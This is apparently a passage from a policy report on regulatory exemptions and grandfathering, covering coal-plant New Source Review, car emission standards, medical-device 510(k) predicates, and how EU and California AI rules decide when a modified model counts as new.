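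The effect may not have lasted. In a draft follow-up, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. By then, the rules had become easier on owners. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that roughly halved the area an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 it introduced the Safe Harbor programme. An owner who joined agreed to protect a base population of woodpeckers and faced no further restrictions if more arrived. This is a growth-only rule in reverse, because it restricts the base and exempts the growth. Safe Harbor removes the reason to keep new birds away, but it is uncertain whether the programme caused the change in the 1990s.

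People can act much faster to get ahead of a rule when it is clearly coming. In spring 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15–20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### A firm's own past or a common benchmark

When a firm's base is set from its own history, the firm gets a larger allowance if it did more of the regulated activity in the past. Suppose two factories each make 100 units a year. The first emits 2 tonnes of a pollutant per unit, and the second, which has already paid for cleaner equipment, emits 1 tonne. If the government gives each factory free permits for 90% of its past emissions, the first gets permits for 180 tonnes and the second gets permits for 90. Both must cover the same 10% shortfall if their emissions stay the same, so the cleaner factory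 gets no credit for having acted early.

With a common benchmark of 1.35 tonnes per unit, the government hands out the same 270 permits in total, but each factory gets 135. The dirty factory is 65 permits short, and the clean one has 35 to sell. Emitting more during the base years no longer gets a factory more permits unless it also produces more.

A benchmark per unit of output still favours firms that were large in the base years, and it leaves them a reason to raise output early. The government could avoid this by giving every firm the same free amount, but firms would then have a reason to split in two and collect it twice.

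A base calculated from past activity gives newcomers nothing unless the regulator makes special provision for them. Under China's draft plan, a plant that started production after 2022 can get quota only through adjustments, which in practice means from a producer that already has some. For new importers, the draft is more generous. It sets the total import quota 20% above the base-year level and reserves the additional amount for companies that did not import in the base years. In the United States, EPA also issued allowances to some new entrants.

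### A base that keeps moving

Updating the base stops it from becoming badly out of date, but it also weakens the charge on growth. Suppose the charge is $p$ per unit above the base, and the base is always last year's output. A firm that produces one extra unit this year pays $p$ now, but its base is one unit higher next year, which saves it $p$ then. At an interest rate $r$, the net cost is

$$p - \frac{p}{1+r} = \frac{pr}{1+r}$$

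If $p$ is €10 and $r$ is 10%, the extra unit costs the firm €0.91, compared with €10 under a fixed base. If the base is instead the average of the previous three years, the extra unit saves a third of €10 in each of the next three years, so its net cost is €1.71. Both figures assume that the firm stays above its base.

The same arithmetic weakens the incentive to cut output. A firm that cuts output by one unit saves €10 this year but loses a free unit next year, worth €9.09 in today's money. The corset did not have this problem, because its base rose at the same rate whatever an individual bank did.

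### A base in chips or training compute

Suppose a government exempted each AI developer's existing computing capacity from a new rule and applied the rule only to growth. It could measure the exempt base by the chips the developer owned on a certain date or the training compute it used over a certain period.

Buying chips early would add little to their cost. A developer that bought $1 billion of chips six months before it needed them, at a capital cost of 8% a year, would pay about $40 million in interest and bear any loss in the chips' value over that time. Unlike refrigerant sold at a loss, the chips would still be useful afterwards. To raise a base measured in training compute, a developer would have to run more or larger training jobs during the base period, and some of them might serve no other purpose.

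Early buying would matter less if the base were fixed and computing grew quickly. If a developer's total computing doubled every six months, roughly as the compute used to train leading systems has, a fixed base would cover 25% of the total after one year and about 6% after two. Doubling the base through early purchases would delay this decline by only six months. If the government updated the base each year to the previous year's level, the exemption would cover 25% of the total every year, however large the developer became.

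Ownership is also easy to rearrange. A group could move chips between subsidiaries, much as banking groups could move business between their banks under the corset, or buy a company for its unused base. Counting the whole group together would remove the gain from transfers within it, but would not address rentals. If a developer rents all its computing from a cloud company, a base measured in owned chips would go to the cloud company, while one measured in compute used would go to the developer.

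Chips are easier to verify than past computation, because a regulator can compare invoices and delivery records with the machines in a data centre. Figures for past training compute have to come from the developer's own logs or from an estimate. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, would perform about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At 30% or 50%, the total would be $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ or $3.9 \times 10^{25}$. The developer would have a reason to claim the higher number, whereas under a compute threshold it benefits from reporting less.

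Backdating the base period prevents developers from expanding in response to the announcement, but the regulator then has to rely on records that nobody kept for this purpose. Announcing the period in advance allows proper measurement but gives developers time to expand. China announced its base years for HFCs in advance and had outside inspectors check every producer's output for those years. Inspections can establish that a company made the refrigerant, but not whether it would have made as much without the quota.

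Release dates raise a similar problem. If a law exempts models released before a certain day, launching a week earlier could make a model fully exempt. A launch just before the deadline would be weak evidence that the developer timed it to gain the exemption, since a company that releases several models a year will often have one near any given date. It would be better to compare releases that the law would cover with releases it would not, much as Lueck and Michael compared forests near the woodpeckers with forests farther away.

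## What happens to exempted plants and products

Firms can increase how much is exempted by expanding before the cut-off date. After that date, the exemption affects how long they keep their old equipment, how much they use it and whether anyone builds new equipment. Economists call stricter standards for newer units *vintage-differentiated regulation*, and have studied these effects mostly for cars and power plants.

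### When an owner replaces an old unit

An owner keeps an old unit as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one, including the cost of complying with any rule that applies to the new one.

Suppose a power plant costs $450 million to build, and its yearly upkeep starts at nothing and rises by $1 million a year. This example leaves out interest, as well as fuel, which costs the same for old and new plants. Over a life of 30 years, construction and upkeep each average $15 million a year, for a total of $30 million, the lowest yearly cost of any lifespan. The owner should therefore replace the plant at age 30, when upkeep alone reaches $30 million a year.

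Now suppose a rule requires new plants, but not old ones, to have pollution controls that cost $150 million to install and $3 million a year to run. Both figures fall within the ranges that *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) quotes for equipment on a 650-megawatt coal boiler. The lowest possible yearly cost of a new plant rises to about $37.6 million. An old plant's upkeep reaches that level when the plant is 37.6 years old, so the owner keeps it 7.6 years longer.

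In general, if a new unit costs $M$ to build, including any required equipment, upkeep rises by $c$ a year and the equipment costs $k$ a year to run, then

$$\text{retirement age of an exempt unit} = \sqrt{\frac{2M}{c}} + \frac{k}{c}$$

In a simplified version of a model that Stavins uses, firms compete, so nobody builds a new plant until the price of electricity is high enough to cover its cost. A rule that makes new plants more expensive raises that price, and the owners of old plants receive the higher price without paying for the equipment the rule requires. They cannot transfer the exemption to a replacement, so they lose a valuable exemption when they scrap an old plant.

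### How a rule on new plants can increase pollution

Suppose the old plant emits 10 units of pollution a year. A new plant would emit 4 without the rule and 1 with it. If there is no rule and the owner replaces the old plant immediately, emissions over 20 years are 20 × 4 = 80. If the rule delays replacement by $T$ years, they are

$$10T + (20 - T) = 20 + 9T$$

This is more than 80 once the delay exceeds 60/9, or about 6.7 years, so the 7.6-year delay in the example above is long enough.

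| Policy | Delay | Emissions over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 80 |
| Rule for new plants; controls cost $150 million to install and nothing to run | 4.6 years | 62 |
| Rule for new plants; controls also cost $3 million a year to run | 7.6 years | 89 |
| Same limit for old and new plants | None | 20 |

The result depends heavily on how clean new plants would be without the rule. If they would emit 8 units a year instead of 4, the rule would raise emissions only if the delay exceeded 15.6 years. If they would emit 10, the same as the old plant, no delay within the 20 years would raise emissions. A rule on new units is therefore most likely to raise emissions when technology is already making those units much cleaner. Stavins considers this the usual situation in environmental regulation.

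The increase is also temporary. After 20 years, the rule with the longer delay has added about 9 units of pollution, but the regulated plant then emits 3 units a year less than an unregulated one would, which offsets the increase in about three more years. Stavins warns that the increase can last a very long time for power plants and buildings, which stay in use for decades.

An exemption can do harm even when the rule reduces pollution. With the 4.6-year delay, emissions fall from 80 to 62, but the same limit on all plants would have cut them to 20. A study may therefore find a benefit if it compares the exemption with having no rule, but it will find a large loss if it compares the exemption with limiting all plants equally.

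### Old and new power plants under the Clean Air Act

Coal-fired power plants are the best-documented case. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and contributes to acid rain. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 limited large boilers whose construction began after 1971 to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet that limit by buying low-sulphur coal.

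In 1977 Congress added a permit programme called New Source Review. It required new large boilers to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise release, which in practice meant installing a *scrubber*, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. Large boilers that generate electricity for sale were exempt if their construction began before 18 September 1978. Between 2002 and 2014, new coal boilers also waited an average of 496 days for a permit.

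In the Clean Air Act, Congress left the regulation of existing plants mostly to the states. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) describes their exemption from federal limits as the law's central mistake. An old plant could lose its exemption if it was modified, but regulators and companies disagreed about what counted as a modification.

Lawmakers expected the exempt plants to close soon. At the time, people thought a coal plant had a useful life of about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker said most of the 200 coal-fired plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. By 2012, according to The Regulatory Review, more than three-quarters of US coal capacity was over 30 years old, and nearly a fifth was over 50.

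Some owners spent heavily to keep exempt plants going. According to court documents, a Duke Energy representative admitted that some of its exempt plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers instead of scrapping them, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit, though inflation probably explains some of the difference.

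Exempted plants may stay open for a long time for reasons other than the exemption. Engineers may have underestimated how long a boiler could last, and an old plant with no remaining construction debt can be cheap to run under any rules. To measure the exemption's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same plants without it.

### Longer life

#### Cars

Emission standards that apply only to new cars can lead people to keep older cars longer. Suppose an old car needs a $900 repair. It is worth $200 as scrap and would be worth $1,000 in working order, so the repair would add only $800 to its value, and the owner scraps it. If stricter standards raise the price of new cars, some buyers will look for used ones instead. If this raises the value of the working car to $1,200, the repair adds $1,000 and the owner pays for it.

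Gruenspecht (1982), whose results Stavins summarises, studied the 1981 US standards for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. He estimated how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, and combined this with an estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car. He calculated that the standards cut new car sales by 2–5% over the first five years. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than without the stricter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start.

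After six years, emissions of all three pollutants were lower than expected without the new standards. By 1990, carbon monoxide was 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons were 15% lower. The early increases are small and calculated from estimated price responses, so modest errors in those estimates could remove them. The evidence that scrapping was delayed is stronger than the evidence that pollution initially rose.

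Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars. He found that this would have reduced pollution more than the standards for new cars did, because it directly targeted older cars, which the standards exempted.

#### Power plants

Two early studies found that US power plants were older where air pollution regulation was stricter. Maloney and Brady (1988) found less investment in new plants under stricter regulation. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that regulation raised the age of utilities' plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983.

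People often cite both as evidence that the exemption delayed retirements. However, as Bialek and colleagues note, both measured the strictness of regulation by how much each state's air quality agency spent. They compared states with more and less regulation, rather than exempt plants with covered ones. A state with many old, dirty plants might spend more on regulating them, which could produce the same pattern.

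*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the boiler study, gives a more direct comparison. It estimates that exemption from New Source Review lowered a coal boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant for 20 years, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44% without the exemption.

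This corresponds to $d$ falling from 4% to 1.6% in the formula for the exempt share at the start of the report. If the total grows at 2% a year, the exempt share would take about 19 years to halve instead of 11.

The 2022 working paper used records from 1985 to 2017 of 1,238 boilers at 429 plants; 542 of the boilers retired in that period. In a simple comparison, exempt boilers were more likely to have retired, which is the opposite of the paper's finding. They were also older and smaller, so the finding depends on adjusting properly for age, size, owner, location and market conditions.

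New Source Review applied to large utility boilers from 1978, to commercial and industrial boilers above 29 megawatts from 1984, and to those above 2.9 megawatts from 1989. These different cut-off dates help researchers compare boilers of similar age under different rules. When Bialek and colleagues looked only at boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, they found smaller effects in the same direction. They suggest that mistakes in identifying exempt boilers may matter more in this smaller sample.

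Younger boilers were generally more likely to last until 2014. But boilers that started up between 1983 and 1992, most of which had to comply with New Source Review, were slightly less likely to last than those from the previous decade. Physical wear alone would not easily explain this.

Evidence from other countries supports the direction of the effect. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, by Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, covers coal-fired generating units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues, the study found that units retired significantly later where the rules for old and new plants differed more. Governments that regulate old plants leniently may also protect them in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence of the effect's size than of its direction.

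Overall, the evidence that exemptions extend the lives of coal plants is fairly strong. The exact number of years is much less certain.

#### Investment in the old plants

Owners of exempt plants have a reason to keep them running but may avoid major improvements that could end the exemption. In 1999 the US government began several cases against power companies that it accused of passing off major upgrades as routine maintenance. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that tougher enforcement reduced capital spending at plants at risk of losing their exemption.

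They found no discernible effect on the plants' emissions or use of other inputs, so the cut in spending does not seem to have done measurable damage in this case. In theory, critics of the exemption had reason to fear that owners would let efficiency decline to avoid triggering the new-plant rules.

### Heavier use

An exemption can increase pollution even if it doesn't change when any plant retires. Electricity companies generally run their cheapest plants first. Scrubbers use electricity and chemicals and raise the fuel needed per unit of electricity by about 2%, so a new plant with a scrubber can cost more to run than an older plant without one. When demand is low, a company may reduce output at the cleaner plant and keep the dirtier one running.

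Stanton (1993) found that US power plants covered by the federal standards for new plants ran less than exempt ones. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the exemption added about 1,150 hours a year to a boiler's operation, or 13% of the year.

Heavier use matters most in the early years, while longer life becomes more important later. For 100 exempt boilers that would each have run 5,000 hours a year without the exemption, the published estimates imply that after one year, heavier use of the 96 that would have survived anyway adds about 110,000 hours. The two or three boilers the exemption saved from retirement add only about 15,000.

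After 20 years, the 44 boilers that would have survived anyway add about 51,000 hours, and the 28 that the exemption has kept open add about 170,000. This illustration assumes the two effects stayed constant, which they probably did not. In the 2022 working paper, the exemption added around 1,000 hours a year until about 2010, but the effect was not statistically significant after that.

Exempt boilers also emitted more for each hour they ran. The 2022 estimate was an additional 2.05 pounds of sulphur dioxide per megawatt of capacity per hour, or about 1,850 short tons a year for a 300-megawatt boiler that runs for 6,000 hours. The higher hourly emissions result directly from not having to meet the limit, while the additional hours and years of operation come from how owners respond to the exemption.

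The evidence on use is reasonably good because power plants have to report their hours and emissions. As with retirements, however, the estimated increase relies on adjustments for differences between exempt and covered boilers, because a simple comparison shows the exempt ones running less.

### Less entry

A stricter rule for newcomers can help the firms already in a market. Stavins describes an industry in which a pollution limit forces every firm to produce less. The price rises, possibly enough to make the firms more profitable than before. Those profits would normally attract competitors until the price fell again, but they can last if new plants face higher costs than existing ones. Established firms may therefore support strict standards for new plants, especially if they have no plans to build any.

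The evidence that such rules reduce construction is fairly consistent. Becker and Henderson (2000), whose research Stavins reviews, studied several US industries between 1963 and 1992 and found that New Source Review significantly reduced the number of new plants. They also found that the exemption helped otherwise unprofitable organic industrial chemical plants survive.

But a new plant may belong to an established company, which usually faces the same standards as a newcomer when it expands. Becker and Henderson's result could therefore reflect less expansion by existing firms, fewer new firms or both. Of the three effects, the one on entry by new firms is the least well measured.

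Newcomers can sometimes avoid the stricter rules by buying an old plant. Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) studied whether companies investing abroad bought existing businesses or built new ones. Their results were consistent with investors favouring existing businesses to benefit from exemptions. A newcomer that buys an old plant still enters the market, but the seller can charge for the exemption and the old plant stays open.

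The rules can also hold back cleaner technologies, such as combined heat and power systems, which save fuel by generating electricity and using the leftover heat. Swift (2000) found that New Source Review could require additional pollution controls on gas turbines that were already very clean. He estimated that these controls cost more than $25,000 per ton of pollution removed, or 25 to 75 times the cost of reductions available at existing plants. Some of the extra cost came from requiring a particular technology, so an equally rigid rule for old plants would not necessarily have avoided it.

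Exemptions don't have a measurable effect in every industry. Levinson (1999) compared commercial printing and paint factories in states with and without exemptions for existing plants and found no significant difference in the age of their equipment. Pollution controls may have been too small a part of the cost of a new factory to change many decisions. By contrast, they made up an estimated 20–27% of capital costs for coal boilers covered by New Source Review.

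### What happened to total pollution

Longer lives and heavier use do not necessarily mean that a rule raised pollution. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that regulation made power plants older, but mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. Stavins suggests this may be because coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a new plant may not have been much cleaner than the one it would have replaced. In the 20-year example above, this is the case where a delay does little harm compared with having no rule.

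In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled how owners run and replace their boilers. He used data on about 1,800 US boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, including those that burned oil and gas. Each year, an owner in the model can scrap a boiler, replace it with one that burns coal or another fuel, add a scrubber, or switch to cleaner coal. Scrapping an exempt boiler ends its exemption.

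In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt from the federal standards for new plants. Heutel calculated that ending the exemption that year would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 by 60%. He then simulated weaker standards for new plants, with the exemption still in place. In this simulation, owners built more new boilers, as the replacement model predicts, but emissions rose because many of these boilers burned coal instead of oil or gas.

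His results therefore suggest that the standards for new plants reduced pollution, even though they reduced investment. The exemption still prevented much larger cuts in pollution. The 60% figure depends on a model that treats a complicated set of limits as a single emissions tax, so it is better evidence that the loss was large than of its exact size.

Estimates of the harm in dollars vary far more. The 2022 working paper put the damage from the exemption's additional sulphur dioxide at $65 billion for 1998 alone, in 2000 dollars, while the published version gives a conservative estimate of up to $2.5 billion a year. The published estimates of delayed retirement and heavier use were higher than the working paper's, so the lower damage figure must come from other parts of the calculation. The two figures may cover different years, but a difference this large is a good reason not to rely on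 either as a precise measure of the harm.

### State rules, fuel prices and ownership

The exemption had less effect where other rules covered old plants. Many states limited sulphur dioxide from existing boilers, usually less strictly than New Source Review did. An old plant that has to buy cleaner coal loses some of its cost advantage over a new one. In the replacement example, a state rule that cost the old plant $3 million a year would make it retire three years earlier, enough to keep 20-year emissions below 80.

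Bialek and colleagues collected these state rules and found that stricter ones weakened the exemption's effects on use, survival and emissions. Exemption added more than 2,500 hours of operation a year for the smallest boilers in counties that met federal air quality standards and had no state limit. In counties that failed the standards, the increase was about 1,900 hours smaller and the effect on survival disappeared. Those counties were under pressure to clean up their air, and their residents and newspapers may have paid more attention to old plants.

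Starting in 1995, a national trading programme for sulphur dioxide also covered old plants. Owners had to hold a permit for each ton they emitted, so they could save money by cutting emissions even at exempt plants. Many installed scrubbers or switched to low-sulphur coal. The gap in emission rates between exempt and non-exempt boilers narrowed, partly because of the programme and partly because some boilers lost their exemption.

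Market conditions can outweigh all of these rules. Linn and McCormack (2017), in *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation*, modelled the US electricity sector between 2005 and 2015, when many coal plants closed. They found that electricity consumption and natural gas prices explained nearly all of the fall in coal plants' profits and the retirements that followed. This is consistent with the boiler study, because an exempt plant can outlast a similar covered plant even while cheap gas pushes both towards closure. Neither a wave of retirements nor a long-lived fleet is therefore good evidence of how much effect an exemption has.

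Ownership also affects when plants close. In *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.*, Trachtman and Alder (2024) found major differences by owner type from 2002 to 2022. Publicly owned and investor-owned utilities retired less coal generation than other owners, and retired it later. Under traditional regulation, utilities could often pass the cost of complying with environmental rules on to customers. Stavins argues that plants in competitive markets are more sensitive to these costs, so the same exemption may affect their owners' decisions more.

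## When something old counts as new

Every exemption by date needs a modification test, because without one an owner could replace every part of a plant, one at a time, and keep the exemption. But a test that is too strict discourages useful work. Suppose a $5 million repair would save an exempt power plant $2 million of fuel a year. If the repair ended the exemption, the owner would also have to install the $150 million pollution controls from the previous section's example, and would probably decide against the repair.

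One solution is to set a spending threshold as a share of the cost of building new. Under US air pollution rules, an old plant generally counts as new if its owner spends more than half the cost of a comparable new plant on replacement parts. For a plant that would cost $450 million to build, the threshold is $225 million. An owner who spends $200 million now and $200 million in five years will have replaced most of the plant, but will exceed the threshold only if the regulator adds the two projects together.

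### Routine maintenance at power plants

The large disputes over coal plants were about a different test, modification, which Congress defined as any physical change, or change in operation, that increases a plant's emissions. Read literally, that definition could include a new valve. EPA therefore excluded "routine maintenance, repair and replacement", but it did not define "routine".

The first major case concerned five coal units at Port Washington, Wisconsin, which had started up between 1935 and 1950. Their owner planned to spend $87.5 million on replacing major parts, including steam drums and air heaters, so that the plant could run until 2010. EPA decided that the work was not routine, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). The court accepted EPA's method of weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. But it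 rejected EPA's emissions forecast, in which the agency assumed that the renovated units would run continuously, although they had never done so.

The five factors have no numerical thresholds, which leaves a lot of room for argument, especially about frequency. Replacing a large section of boiler tubes may happen once or twice in a boiler's life but every year somewhere in the industry. In August 2003, a federal court in Ohio ruled against Ohio Edison over work of this kind. That month, a court in North Carolina accepted Duke Energy's argument that "routine" should be judged by what was normal across the industry.

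The Duke case went to the U.S. Supreme Court over how to measure an increase in emissions. Suppose a repair makes a boiler more efficient, so that it emits 3% less per hour at the same output. The boiler is now cheaper to run, and the company uses it for 5,500 hours a year instead of 5,000. Annual emissions change by a factor of

$$0.97 \times \frac{5{,}500}{5{,}000} = 1.067$$

Suppose a repair cuts a power plant's hourly emissions by 3% but lets it run 10% more hours, so that its annual emissions rise by 6.7%. Duke Energy wanted regulators to use the hourly measure, under which replacing worn parts would seldom count as a modification. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the Supreme Court held that EPA could use annual emissions for its permit programme, even though it used hourly emissions for the older federal standards. The annual measure fits the purpose of the rule better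 because people are exposed to the plant's total emissions, but it also means that a repair can end a plant's exemption by allowing it to run more.

EPA had meanwhile tried to replace the five factors with a cost threshold. Under a rule it issued in 2003, replacing parts with equivalent ones would have counted as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of a new unit and didn't change the basic design. For a $450 million unit, the limit would have been $90 million per project, so five projects could have cost as much as a new unit without ending the old unit's exemption. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in *New York v. EPA* (2006) because the statute Congress wrote covers "any physical change".

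#### What owners did

Some owners settled, including American Electric Power, which agreed in 2007 to install about $4.6 billion of pollution controls. That settlement probably improved air quality more than any definition of "routine" did. Other owners spent less on plants that were at risk of losing their exemption. EPA had warned in a 2002 report to the president that its permit programme was blocking projects that would have made old plants more efficient and reliable. But Bushnell and Wolfram found no measurable damage from the cuts in spending.

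Owners could also influence the forecast. Under rules EPA adopted in 2002, an owner can compare a plant's past emissions with the owner's projection of future emissions, leaving out growth that the owner attributes to demand for electricity. Before a $65 million overhaul at its Monroe plant in Michigan in 2010, DTE Energy predicted that emissions would rise but attributed the increase to demand. The government sued, and an appeals court allowed the case to continue in 2013 and again in 2017. In December 2017, EPA announced that it would no longer second-guess forecasts if owners had followed the proper procedure in making them.

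### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The legal test for power plants is whether an old plant has changed too much, while the test for medical devices in the US is whether a new device is similar enough to an old one. When Congress introduced safety review for devices in 1976, it let manufacturers keep selling most devices already on the market. It also let them sell a new device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was "substantially equivalent" to one of these. This route is called 510(k) clearance after a section of the statute, and the older device is called the *predicate*.

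A new device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as its predicate and the same technological characteristics. If the characteristics differ, the manufacturer has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This often requires laboratory tests but no clinical trial. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full review of a high-risk device.

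A predicate can itself have been cleared through 510(k), so small differences can add up. Suppose a reviewer cannot detect a 3% increase in a device's failure rate, and each new device fails 3% more often than its predicate. After 20 clearances, the failure rate is $1.03^{20} \approx 1.81$ times the original, although no single comparison showed a noticeable difference. Devices can also improve at each step, but nobody has to compare the twentieth device with the first, or with the best one available.

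*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The chain of predicates, the earlier devices used to show equivalence, runs through 95 devices and more than five decades, back to designs that surgeons had largely abandoned. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

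A power plant's exemption ends when the plant closes, but a medical device can stay on sale after its predicate is recalled. The FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen, a mesh sling for treating incontinence, in 1996. The company recalled it in 1999, but by then it had served as a predicate for another manufacturer's sling, which stayed on sale.

#### The Institute of Medicine and the recall figures

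The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) system. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance could not reliably check safety and effectiveness, because it mostly tests for similarity to devices that may never have been reviewed for either. It recommended designing a new system instead of repairing the old one. The committee thought the available data were too poor to tell whether devices on the market were generally unsafe.

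In the same year, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen published *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, a study of the 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. They found that 80 of the devices (71%) had gone through 510(k) clearance and 21 (19%) had gone through full review. Another 8 had been exempt from both.

These figures do not show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous than others. The FDA was clearing about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and approving only a few dozen through full review, so the 510(k) share of serious recalls was lower than its share of new devices. Full review is also meant for riskier products, so the two groups are not comparable. The better evidence in the study is that dozens of devices the FDA had treated as suitable for the easier route had life-threatening faults.

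The FDA replied that it should keep the 510(k) process but was open to improving it. Its later reforms mostly restrict which predicates manufacturers can use:

- In 2014 it told manufacturers that they could not take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another.
- In 2016 it began to require full review for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.
- In 2019 it created an option for some familiar types of device, whose makers can meet set performance criteria instead of matching a predicate.
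- In 2023 it proposed that manufacturers should prefer predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems.

The 2019 option addresses drift most directly because it holds devices to a fixed criterion, which does not loosen when the last device was slightly worse. But it covers only a limited group of devices. The FDA reported in 2018 that almost a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, which suggests that comparisons with old devices were still common.

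### The tests in AI rules

AI models and the products built on them change much more often than boilers or artificial hips. Developers retrain them, attach them to other software and use them to train their successors. There are now four tests for whether the result counts as new, and each applies in different circumstances.

#### Significant changes to high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applications, or in certain regulated products. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin to apply is generally exempt until it undergoes "significant changes" in its design, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the explanatory part of the 2026 amendments, confirms that the system must then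 meet all the high-risk duties, including an assessment of whether it conforms to the law.

The Act does not define "significant change", but one of its original recitals treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That definition is hard to apply to an exempt system, which never had a first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

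The amended text makes no express exception for changes that reduce risk. If a company found that its old recruitment software ranked women unfairly low, redesigning it to correct the fault could make the full set of duties apply. The company might then leave the fault in place, much as the owner at the start of this section left the plant unrepaired. An exception for safety fixes would help, but companies would have an incentive to describe other upgrades as safety fixes.

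#### One-third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, whether a modified general-purpose model counts as new depends on who modifies it. A model modified by its original provider always remains the same model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does after the large initial training run as part of one lifecycle. Another company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a change as significant, as an indication, if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

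The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the one-third figure and describes such cases as exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

An earlier draft of the guidelines was far stricter on original providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. For a model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, this is 0.002% of the original compute, so nearly every serious update would have counted as a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the changes, reports that the final guidelines apply the compute test only to downstream companies.

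Treating upgraded versions as the same model does not always favour the provider. Where the duties already apply, the provider must keep its documents up to date and assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including after each upgrade. But models released before August 2025 have a later compliance deadline, and under the same definition their upgraded versions get that later deadline too.

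The figure of one-third is a judgment rather than a measured turning point. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed counting fine-tuning towards a US compute threshold once it passed 15% of the original training compute. They started from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest reduction they considered statistically reliable was 2%, and the increase in compute that achieves it is

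$$0.98^{-1/0.15} - 1 = 14.4\%$$

By the same formula, one-third more compute reduces the error by about 4.2%. The formula describes general training, but fine-tuning on carefully chosen material can improve a model much more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, which is too little to reach either percentage threshold.

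A lower threshold would cover a very large number of developers. In December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. The Commission generally requires a modifier who passes the one-third threshold to document only the change and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

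The guidelines do not settle what happens when several companies modify a model one after another. Four companies could each use 30% of the original model's compute, for a total of 120%, and each would stay below the one-third threshold. The changes could add up, as they do in a 510(k) chain. To prevent this, Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed counting fine-tuning in the aggregate.

#### California and the Code of Practice

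California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification qualifies. This is more transparent than EPA's undefined "routine", but it lets the regulated company set the threshold.

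The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similarity test closer to 510(k). A signatory can skip some steps, such as independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must have no materially different ways of causing the risk in question, it must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing known about its design, tools or safeguards should increase the risk.

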